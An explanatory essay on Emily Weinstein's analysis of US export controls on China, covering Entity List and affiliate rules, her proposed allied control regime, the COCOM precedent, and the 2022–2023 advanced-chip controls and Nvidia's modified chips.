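# Emily Weinstein on the design of US export controls for semiconductors and AI

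## Export control tools and her early work on Chinese company lists

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The main US rules for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these rules, issues the licences and punishes violations. Since Congress passed a new export control statute in 2018, much of BIS's work has concerned China, and semiconductors in particular.

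Emily S. Weinstein studied Chinese technology policy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, before she became a senior adviser at the Commerce Department. According to her CSET biography, *Emily S. Weinstein*, she worked there on China's research system, talent flows and technology transfer. Her views matter partly because of her later job and partly because she made early claims that events can test. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), delivered to a body that advises Congress, Weinstein argued that export controls cause delays and that nobody should expect them to cripple China's high-tech sectors. She added that unilateral controls would be ineffective because China could buy elsewhere.

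### How BIS decides that an export needs a licence

An exporter first checks the item against the Commerce Control List, a set of technical descriptions kept by BIS. An item that matches one may need a licence, depending on its destination. Items that fall under the EAR but match nothing on the list are labelled EAR99. They are mostly low-technology consumer goods and usually ship without a licence.

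Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes lists of restricted parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The bureau's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains that such restrictions may apply even to EAR99 items, as may restrictions on end use. An exporter who knows that a product will be used to make chemical weapons needs a licence whatever the product or destination. Separate rules limit what Americans themselves may do to support certain weapons programmes and military intelligence bodies, even when no item under the EAR is transferred.

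The item, end-user and end-use controls apply only to items "subject to the EAR". Products that foreign companies make abroad often fall outside this category. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) brings some foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction because they were produced with US technology, software or equipment.

The US used these tools in sequence against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, after which suppliers needed a licence to send it even ordinary American parts. Foreign factories could still sell it goods outside US jurisdiction, so in 2020 the Commerce Department targeted those sales with an FDPR written for Huawei.

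In June 2026, BIS fined the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million under the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Two German subsidiaries had produced sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components were direct products of US technology or software, and Bosch had knowledge that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. The German-made goods therefore needed US licences. BIS also found that Bosch's small US export compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020.

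### Military-civil fusion and Washington's lists

A government that controls exports by end user must be able to tell military customers from civilian ones. Weinstein's early work examined why this is hard in China. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the civilian technology sector and the defence sector, so that technology, people and money can pass between them. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2014–15.

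Weinstein (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described technology moving both ways between China's civilian and military sectors, with private firms bringing it into military use. A Chinese state think tank reported in 2019 that the number of private firms qualified for defence contracting had risen from over 500 to more than 2,300 since 2013. Defence research was moving into commercial use much more slowly. A Chinese analysis from the same year estimated that 15 percent of it was commercialised, against 50 to 60 percent in developed countries.

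Her most concrete evidence concerned universities. Northwestern Polytechnical University held ten wholly owned subsidiaries through a single holding company. In August 2020, BIS added one of them, Xi'an Overland Science and Technology, to the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire American items on behalf of a party already on the list and for People's Liberation Army (PLA) programmes. Tsinghua University's holding company had a larger network of firms under it, one of which sold designated military products free of value-added tax.

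Northwestern Polytechnical belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that China's industry ministry administers directly. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, which Weinstein wrote with Ryan Fedasiuk in December 2020, examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defence firms had directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them, and three quarters of those recruits came from the Seven Sons. The report urged policymakers to identify which forms of collaboration, and with which universities, carry the greatest risk. The concentration of recruits in seven universities suggests that this is feasible, at least for recruitment.

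Analysts disagreed about how alarming China's military-civil fusion was. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021) that the Trump administration's often exaggerated messaging had created myths about fusion. In CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, her article for Foreign Policy that month, Weinstein stressed that civilian entities across China were already supporting the military. They disagreed less than the titles suggest. CNAS called the concerns legitimate, and Weinstein reported that Chinese leaders themselves thought integration had a long way to go.

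Her recommendations in March 2021 were mostly about knowledge. Weinstein advised the new Biden administration to avoid policies aimed at crippling or changing China's system, and to improve America's ability to see what it was dealing with. She proposed:

- an interagency working group on military-civil fusion, with quarterly reports;
- a repository of open-source due diligence material for universities and companies;
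- Chinese-language and area expertise for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the board that oversees company auditors;
- a stronger government capacity to audit supply chains and find chokepoints, meaning inputs that few suppliers can provide and that are hard to replace.

She opposed a single government-wide definition of military-civil fusion, which she thought would hamper agencies within their own jurisdictions. She also admitted that better information would not fix everything. CSET had found a Chinese government account of a chip-design training session that the American firm Synopsys apparently held at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, whose military link was clear from its name.

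In the spring of 2021, Weinstein turned to the US government lists that named Chinese companies. The same company could appear on several lists, and each had a different legal effect.

| List | Department | Effect of a listing in mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Suppliers need a licence for items under the EAR |
| Section 1237 list (1999 defence act) | Defense | Names the company; basis of the November 2020 investment ban |
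| Section 1260H list (2021 defence act) | Defense | Names the company; carries no sanction of its own |
| Executive Order 14032 list | Treasury | Americans may not buy the company's securities |

In March 2021 a federal judge granted the phone maker Xiaomi a preliminary injunction against its designation on the older Pentagon list, created under section 1237, for lack of substantial evidence. In *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion and Section 1260H*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Brunner and Weinstein (2021) judged the newer provision more precise. It focused on the military, whereas section 1237 had covered much of the Chinese state, and it added a class of "military-civil fusion contributors", such as firms with military production licences or firms in fusion enterprise zones. But it kept the phrase "affiliated with", which the court cases had shown to be hard to define. They recommended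 tighter terms and wanted policymakers to invoke fusion only in targeted ways, since careless use would invite more lawsuits.

Biden issued Executive Order 14032 on 3 June 2021, with 59 companies in its annex. In another co-written Lawfare article, CSET's *The Strategic and Legal Implications of Biden's New China Sanctions*, Weinstein compared the annex with the Pentagon's lists. It omitted 16 companies on the section 1237 list, including Sugon, whose semiconductors helped to monitor Uighurs. The annex included the chipmaker SMIC but not its subsidiaries, which were on the section 1260H list. The aviation trader CATIC was on none of the three lists, although its parent was on all of them and the State Department had sanctioned CATIC itself in 2004, 2005 and 2006.

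The article also found the order too broad in places. The order did not define "defense and related materiel sector", so a blockchain start-up with roots in a state university might fall under it. The article recommended that sanctions and lists be "clear and deconflicted" and serve economic competitiveness as well as defence. This is a fair demand but hard to meet, because a definition narrow enough to hold up in court misses subsidiaries, and widening it to include them also brings in many harmless firms.

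The lists have since grown and become loosely linked, but they remain separate. The Pentagon added dozens of entities to the section 1260H list on 8 June 2026, including some of China's largest listed companies in AI, robotics and semiconductors, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) judges that being on the list now creates risk for anyone supplying the company with items under the EAR and makes a Treasury investment listing more likely.

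### What naming a company leaves open

In August 2022, Weinstein called end-user controls necessary for items that are widely available and have many benign civilian uses, where controlling the item itself would also affect harmless buyers. But she argued that end-user controls achieve less than the people who use them hope.

One reason is fusion, which aims to make the distinction between civilian and military end users "essentially nonexistent". An exporter who checks a university spin-off against the Entity List learns only whether BIS has named it, not where its research ends up. This argument is stronger the further fusion has progressed, and her own 2021 figures describe a policy in its early stages. She had documented ownership ties and hiring, which make transfer to the military easier, but she had not measured the transfer itself, and she said the success of the university firms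 was difficult to measure.

Her other main argument was that when only one country lists a company, suppliers in other countries can still sell to it. Her example was iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that BIS put on the Entity List in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. Because the United States had acted alone, she told the commission, iFlytek and others "have continued to thrive" in China and in third countries. Most allies at the time lacked the legal power to impose end-user controls like this on specific companies.

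The iFlytek case only weakly supports her argument. Her sources were a news article from February 2020 and the company's own announcement of a 62 percent rise in net profit for the first half of 2021. That growth shows that the listing did not ruin iFlytek, but not that foreign suppliers replaced American ones. The profit might have come from strong demand at home, and nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the listing. The Huawei case supports her better. She also cited a 2021 study by Paul Triolo, which found that Beijing was ordering Chinese companies to phase out American chips while exempting Japanese, South Korean, European and Taiwanese ones. She thought even a broader FDPR would work only briefly before companies moved production to escape it.

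Another criticism is that listed companies can trade through affiliates and new names, but this is only partly Weinstein's. Her 2021 complaints about missing subsidiaries concerned the investment sanctions and the Pentagon's lists. For the Entity List, the evidence comes mainly from BIS and its enforcement cases. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence admitted to unlicensed exports and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, one of its customers was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, the same university as in the Synopsys story.

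### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a "legally distinct" test, under which a listing covered a company's branches, even those using a different name, but not subsidiaries that were separate legal entities. BIS could list a subsidiary too, but each addition required a majority vote of an interdepartmental committee. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS conceded that listed companies could set up new foreign firms to evade the controls, and that it had spent substantial effort on further rules to address them.

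The new rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically restricts any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by parties on the Entity List, and it treats affiliates of listed military end users and some sanctioned parties the same way. Listed owners' stakes are added together, so the rule applies to a chip designer if one listed firm holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent. The rule also counts indirect ownership. If a listed parent owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule covers both, although the parent's economic share of B is only a quarter. Companies below the 50 percent threshold are not automatically restricted, but BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that calls for more checks.

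The rule addresses the problem of affiliates that Weinstein's cases illustrate. Had it existed in 2020, listing Northwestern Polytechnical would have covered all ten of its wholly owned subsidiaries at once. It also shifts the work of finding out who owns a customer from BIS to exporters, who are strictly liable for mistakes. Her proposed repository of due diligence material would be most useful for this work.

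The rule does much less about fusion, because many of the links she described involve no ownership. Her 2021 testimony covered industry alliances that bring together universities, state firms and military institutes, and a scholarship that obliges graduates to work in the defence industry for at least five years. The rule tests shareholdings, so it does not detect either kind of link. It also does not stop a foreign supplier whose goods are outside US jurisdiction.

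The Affiliates Rule had been in force for only six weeks when its suspension began on 10 November 2025, so BIS had little chance to find out how well it worked. The United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in exchange China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced on 9 October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that the US suspension covered affiliates in every country, although the deal was with China alone. Weinstein had observed in August 2022 that China was assembling legal tools for retaliation but had not yet fully used them. Three years later, the United States was willing to suspend one of its own rules to get China's rare earth controls lifted.

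The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, the bureau published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities by two months, as Xinhua reported in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

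The old test therefore applies in December 2026, and a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company is not subject to Entity List restrictions until BIS names it. BIS added no one to the list in the first half of 2026, by Miller & Chevalier's count. The 50 percent test returns in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

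## Her 2022 case for a new allied export control regime

Between May and August 2022, Weinstein argued in three texts that the United States should create a new export control regime with its allies. If all the main suppliers imposed the same controls, a Chinese company that could not buy from an American firm could no longer turn to a Japanese or European one. She wrote the first, "COCOM's daughter?", for the trade journal WorldECR (2022) with Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. The title refers to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Her Foreign Affairs article, *Making War More Difficult to Wage* (2022), followed in July, and she presented the plan to the US-China commission on 3 August.

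Weinstein noted in July that senior Commerce officials had also been calling for a new regime for months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) reported in August that the Commerce Department was sounding out a small group of countries that could respond quickly to new challenges.

### Limits of the four existing regimes

Governments coordinate export controls through four informal arrangements. Members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government then controls those items under its own law.

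| Regime | Items covered | Russia a member? | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missile | Yes | No |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | Yes | No |

All four regimes work by consensus, so Russia can block changes to three of the lists. The other members cannot expel it without its consent, and in 2022 it chaired the missile regime. Russia has since obstructed updates to the Wassenaar lists and used the information exchange there to gather intelligence, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a Texas National Security Review study of COCOM and the current China controls.

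Even without Russia, the regimes could not have done what Weinstein wanted, because their mandates cover only weapons and the items needed to make them. Under its founding document, Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Wolf and Weinstein named four problems that these limits exclude: China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, the security of allied supply chains, the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses, and military-civil fusion in China and Russia.

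The regime lists also limited what most allies could legally control. Weinstein cited a 2020 study by the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, which found that the EU adopted the regimes' controls one for one and could not add its own. Except in cases involving weapons of mass destruction or arms embargoes, most allied governments could not restrict an unlisted item based on its destination, buyer or use. They could not, for example, stop a shipment of ordinary traffic cameras to a surveillance project in Xinjiang. When earlier US administrations asked allies for wider controls, the allies said the law did not allow them.

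But after Russia invaded Ukraine, allied governments amended their laws within weeks and restricted many commercial goods for Russia and Belarus. Wolf and Weinstein took this as proof that allies can legislate when they want to, but they expected the effort to fade unless governments created permanent laws and institutions to sustain it.

### The proposed design

The founding members would be "techno-democracies", meaning democracies that produce advanced technology. Weinstein wanted to build on the coalition against Russia, which she counted at 38 countries including Taiwan. She called Taiwan's membership imperative for practical and moral reasons, since talks about chip supply chains make little sense without the home of the world's largest chipmaker. Taiwan's place in the coalition was less settled than her count suggests, as it was not among the 37 partners that BIS listed in *Six Months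 Into Russian Invasion, Commerce Actions Making a Difference* (2022) as having adopted similar controls.

Members would begin by stating in a common document the measures they were already taking against Russia. They would then agree on a charter and start identifying items, end users and end uses to control. A proposed control would qualify if it served a traditional non-proliferation goal that Russia was blocking elsewhere, or if it addressed one of the problems outside the old mandates.

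Wolf and Weinstein suggested a joint military end-use control as the first new measure. It would cover items not on any regime's list that were going to countries under arms embargoes. An exporter would need a licence if it knew, or its government had notified it, that the end user or end use was military. The United States and several allies already had versions of this rule for China and Russia, so the work would mostly be aligning them. This was a sensible place to start, although military-civil fusion would make the rule hard to apply to Chinese buyers.

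Each member of the regime would need legal authority to impose list-based, end-user and end-use controls on specific countries, including China. It would also have to fund its export control agency properly, and harmonise its licensing policies and coordinate enforcement with the other members.

In return, members would remove most export control barriers to commercial and defence trade among themselves, as long as the goods stayed in member countries. Most US extraterritorial controls, such as the FDPR, would no longer apply to exports from those countries, so manufacturers there would follow their own government's rules without having to follow US rules too. The United States had already offered this exemption to the coalition against Russia.

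The design left some difficult questions open. Wolf and Weinstein criticised the consensus rule but did not propose an alternative voting rule, and allies who disagree about China could deadlock a new body too. They said the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, but listed how to distinguish security from protectionism as a question for further study. That question would come up constantly in a regime whose aims include countering China's economic dominance. Weinstein told the commission that creating the regime was "relatively simple" on the American side, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave the government the authority. She expected it to be harder to bring the allies and their legal systems along.

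### The evidence from Russia

Weinstein's main evidence that joint controls work was the collapse in trade with Russia in 2022. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had told Congress that the value of US exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories fell by 95.9 percent between 24 February and 1 July, compared with the same period in 2021. She also cited a White House statement that two large tank plants had halted work for lack of foreign parts, and a Russian government forecast that GDP could fall by 12.4 percent that year.

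The 95.9 percent figure is weak evidence for her argument. BIS had started to require licences for these goods and was refusing most applications, so legal American sales were bound to collapse. The figure would probably have been similar if the United States had acted alone. It measures American exporters' compliance with the rules and doesn't show whether Russia found other suppliers.

Sherrod Brown (2022), who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, gave a more useful number that July when he said that exports to Russia from all the sanctioning countries had fallen by 60 percent. His figure covers more than newly controlled items, so the two are not directly comparable, and financial sanctions also contributed to the fall. But it indicates that the coalition as a whole was selling Russia far less.

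Later evidence is less favorable to the controls. Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that Russia's economy grew by 3.6 percent in 2023 and that its military obtained Western technology through third countries. The same essay described inflation above 8 percent and interest rates above 20 percent, so the sanctions had still done some harm. In August 2022, Weinstein thought that Beijing was mostly respecting the US controls, apart from a small number of firms. The later workarounds suggest that a regime of producer countries also needs some leverage over the countries through which goods are resold. A coalition could still be more effective than one country acting alone, since Russia might well have found replacements faster if its European and Asian suppliers had kept selling to it.

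Weinstein warned against expecting the same from China. "China is not Russia", she told the commission. China had pushed for technological self-sufficiency since the early 2000s, well before most of the US controls, and could take some technologies from research to production domestically. It is also central to many supply chains, so broad controls would hurt the countries imposing them. She thought allies were unlikely to treat China as they had treated Russia unless it invaded Taiwan.

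This warning creates a problem for her proposal, because if allies will not act against China short of an invasion, they have little reason to join a body whose purposes include doing so. Her answer was that with laws and information-sharing channels already in place, the allies could act quickly in a crisis without having to build a coalition from nothing. That is a good argument for changing allied laws early, but a weaker one for expecting the regime to restrict much trade with China in peacetime.

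### Satellites and the case against acting alone

Weinstein's main objection to unilateral controls is that foreign suppliers can replace American ones. This substitution also hurts American companies, because the foreign competitor earns the revenue that the American seller loses and can spend some of it on improving its product.

Her example was satellites, which she and Tim Hwang had examined in CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* the month before. In 1999, after concerns that technology transfers were helping China's missile programme, the US government moved satellites from the Commerce Control List to the State Department's list of munitions. No ally did the same. The US share of world satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. BIS later estimated that export controls had cost the industry between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales between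 2009 and 2012. Meanwhile, China became a leading space power, partly by developing its own technology.

Weinstein concluded that the government had "inadvertently destroyed the competitiveness" of the industry, a stronger claim than these figures support. Four of the ten years came before the policy changed, and it is unclear from the two endpoints how much of the fall had already happened by 1999. Foreign manufacturers might also have become more competitive regardless of US policy. The BIS estimate is better evidence because it concerns losses from the controls themselves, and it suggests real but smaller damage.

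She also stated the general rule too strongly when she testified that unilateral controls "have proven to be ineffective and eventually counterproductive". The narrower claim in the 2018 act is that they are generally less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources". With Wolf, she had accepted that unilateral controls can work in the short term. This more careful version fits the evidence better, because the delay a unilateral control causes depends on how long other suppliers need to replace the American product.

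### Technical expertise and data

Choosing what to control therefore requires knowing who else makes a product and how hard it is to copy. Wolf and Weinstein wanted the United States and its allies to hire many more specialists in emerging technologies, because their agencies had developed around nuclear, missile and other weapons technology. They noted that the US system was short of resources but still had more per head than its allies' systems.

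In August, Weinstein proposed a task force on supply chain chokepoints. Much of the relevant information is behind paywalls, in company records or known to researchers. The task force would collect it, remove details that could identify firms or help their competitors, and pass the results to the government. It would look for both Chinese and American vulnerabilities, such as US dependence on Chinese lithium and pharmaceuticals. She also asked Congress to create an independent centre, outside the intelligence agencies, to follow science and technology worldwide using unclassified sources.

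Such work could draw on Chinese publications. A CSET colleague of Weinstein's analysed 35 articles that a Chinese state newspaper ran in 2018 on technologies that China had to import. In one, the general manager of SMEE, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, said that his company could not reproduce the Dutch firm ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, even if ASML handed over the blueprints. A joint control on such machines should delay China much longer than a control on something its engineers can copy.

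BIS has since gained investigators, but few of the specialists she had in mind. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the side of BIS that handles licensing and writes rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although annual licence applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Enforcement positions grew from 171 to 247 by 2024. The auditors found that BIS had made no comprehensive long-term workforce plan since 2016. It also kept information in separate systems, so the other departments that review licences could not easily see all the relevant information.

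Conditions at BIS got worse in 2025. The White House withheld $20 million from the bureau, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senior engineers and leading experts on the regulations left. Timura and Toussaint (2026) reported in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that by January 2026, licence processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

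The administration now wants a much larger bureau. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and that BIS asked for $450 million for 2027. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that enforcement staff were "spread too thin". He requested an increase from 299 enforcement positions to 669, with 65 officials overseas instead of 25. He also requested 38 new positions for engineers and technical experts, about one for every ten new enforcement positions, mainly to support enforcement cases. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which suggests that BIS is punishing violations more severely but is little evidence of whether it is choosing the right items to control.

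Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* that the bureau still lacks complete information on sensitive goods leaving third countries. Goods reach Russia through such countries, and an allied regime that pooled customs data could help supply the missing information. Weinstein's task force would also have relied on companies to share information. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, observed in November that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement.

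### The Cold War precedent

Wolf and Weinstein left the lessons of COCOM for later research. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran this committee from 1949 to 1994. It had no treaty, but its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

COCOM probably did cause delays. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet buying and spying had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the remaining gap to the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing the technology it obtained. Chinese firms are far better at this, so the same controls might cause shorter delays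 today.

The committee also struggled to hold its own members to the controls. In the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submanrine propellers. Toshiba at first refused but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. A formal regime can therefore suffer from the same substitution that Weinstein described for unilateral controls, once one member believes that another is cheating.

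COCOM's early unity also depended on unusual conditions. According to Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, the allies relied on American aid when the committee began. By the 1980s they had leading manufacturers of their own and wanted shorter control lists, while Washington wanted longer ones. When the United States tried to enforce its preferences through extraterritorial sanctions, it caused crises within NATO. Wolf and Weinstein's offer of relief from extraterritorial controls would remove this source of resentment, but the United States would lose a way to press allies who enforce the rules badly.

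The economic obstacle is greater now. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded a tenth of COCOM members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore judge COCOM more favourably, arguing that it restricted military technology far better than today's controls do, according to Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow*. Both accounts are compatible with Weinstein's view that a standing body is better than improvised coordination. COCOM's decisions applied to every member at once, whereas Washington has announced current controls before its partners, and Chinese firms have used the interval to stockpile chips and manufacturing equipment.

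### Allied coordination since 2022

By September 2025, the allies had not built the regime she proposed. That month, *Hard Then, Harder Now* described the effort against China as "neither multilateral nor institutionalized". Wassenaar continues with 42 participating countries, but each decides for itself whether to approve an export. On China, Washington has negotiated mostly with one government at a time, and the resulting rules differ by country. No partner has an equivalent of the FDPR.

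Coordination has weakened further under the second Trump administration. Timura and Toussaint reported in January 2026 that BIS had reduced, but not ended, its work with key allies. The legal problem also persists. When the United States began including export controls in its trade talks in 2025, Borman cautioned that it still had to ask whether the other country had the legal authority, or even the "political will", to impose them.

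## Her assessment of the October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022, two months after Weinstein presented her plan for an allied regime, BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for allies to do the same. Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary responsible, explained in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over its competitors. For advanced chips, she said, it would now seek "as large of a lead as possible", mainly because of China's military uses of AI.

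### What the rules restricted

The rules required a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds, or computers containing them, to China. An FDPR extended this requirement to foreign-made chips. An end-use control covered items for Chinese supercomputers capable of at least 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion operations a second, within a specified physical volume. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, BIS also restricted many more products made abroad with American technology.

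For chipmaking, BIS added certain tools that only American companies produced to the control list. It also restricted all American tools and components going to Chinese factories that could make any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the computing, with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

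US citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help such factories, even if all the equipment was foreign. Earlier US-persons controls generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a prohibited end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that military-civil fusion made this hard to know, so the new control applied even when they could not determine the precise end use. This largely avoids the problem of separating military customers from civilian ones, which Weinstein raised in her early work, because the licence requirement depends on how advanced the factory is.

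BIS would presume denial for most applications. Factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies received case-by-case review.

### The A100 and the A800

The new control covered a chip only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and score at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

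NVIDIA (2021) lists the A100, then its flagship data-centre chip, at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The chip's score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, which gives the same score. Nvidia also advertised double these speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule did not count the doubled speeds.

| | Threshold in October 2022 | A100 | A800 |
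|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange with other chips | 600 GB/s or more | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Processing score | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Licence needed for China | If both are met | Yes | No |

A month later, Chinese server makers were offering a new Nvidia chip, the A800. Euronews (2022) reported that a distributor listed it with a data exchange rate of 400 GB/s. Nvidia had slowed the chip's connection but did not reduce its processing power. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, but Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

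### The December 2022 interview

Weinstein discussed the controls that December with the National Bureau of Asian Research, a think tank where she was a nonresident fellow. In *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* (2022), she predicted "strategic delays or extra costs" for Chinese AI but did not expect the controls to stop China's technological development. She noted that the internet company Baidu expected little effect on its business. Only Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of NAND flash, was at major risk of shutting down.

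She thought the controls would have a big impact on the most advanced chips, but told policymakers to assume that companies would look for workarounds. Nvidia's A800 chip did not necessarily worry her. She wanted Nvidia to keep making money, as long as this did not harm national security. She was generally less concerned about specific technologies than about specific companies, because the United States could not compete with China if American, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch firms were struggling.

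Her advice on ASML followed from this concern. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and China already could not buy them. Weinstein suggested letting China buy ASML's more mature machines, so that the allies would keep the chokepoint and the company would keep much of its profit. She also welcomed the pairing of export controls with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. She said a similar combination might benefit batteries and solar panels, but warned that Washington had already angered South Korea by excluding its batteries from US subsidies because they contained Chinese components.

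She understood why the administration had acted alone. Doing so was quicker and worked in the short run, and she suspected that the midterm elections, the G20 summit and Biden's meeting with Xi had influenced the timing. But she thought the administration had essentially handed allies a list of banned products when it should have had the difficult conversations with them first. She wanted it to use the FDPR as little as possible. Allies have less reason to cooperate if they expect the United States to impose extraterritorial controls anyway.

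This position was more moderate than her August testimony and closer to her article with Wolf. She expected unilateral controls to become counterproductive only if allies did not join. She also asked only that allies join the existing controls, and no longer argued for a new institution.

Weinstein was too hopeful when she said the rules provided for removing the FDPR and other unilateral elements once the controls became multilateral. The passage on chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule is narrower. In it, the Bureau promises to replace the unilateral control if "a relevant multilateral export control regime" adopts its own, so a deal among a few allies would not be enough. The obvious regime was Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto.

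### How BIS closed the A800 gap

Weinstein was right that companies would design around the thresholds, but the A800 soon failed her test. BIS decided that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted them from 17 November 2023.

The new rule no longer used the data exchange rate as a criterion. As CSET explained, any data-centre chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which covered the A800 immediately. BIS also worried that Chinese companies could use weaker chips in larger numbers, so it covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it tends to be higher for newer, more efficient designs. A chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square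 millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a full licence. A chip with the same score on 800 square millimetres has a density of 3, so the exporter can use a faster procedure. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls this middle category a "gray zone" aimed at modified chips like the A800.

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and the H800, a similarly modified version of Nvidia's newer H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025), and the model was far better than analysts had expected from a Chinese firm. The gap in the controls therefore had consequences, although nobody knows how good R1 would have been with worse chips.

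Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with another modified chip, the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the second Trump administration first required a licence for it and then, in August 2025, approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

### YMTC and the size of the delay

YMTC's prospects got worse days after the interview, when BIS put the company on the Entity List. But it survived, and in the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 16.5 percent of the world's NAND flash, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, as Kwon (2026) reported in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. It ranked fifth by revenue because it sold fewer of the expensive products that businesses buy. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonds the wafers, which has helped it add layers with the equipment it already has.

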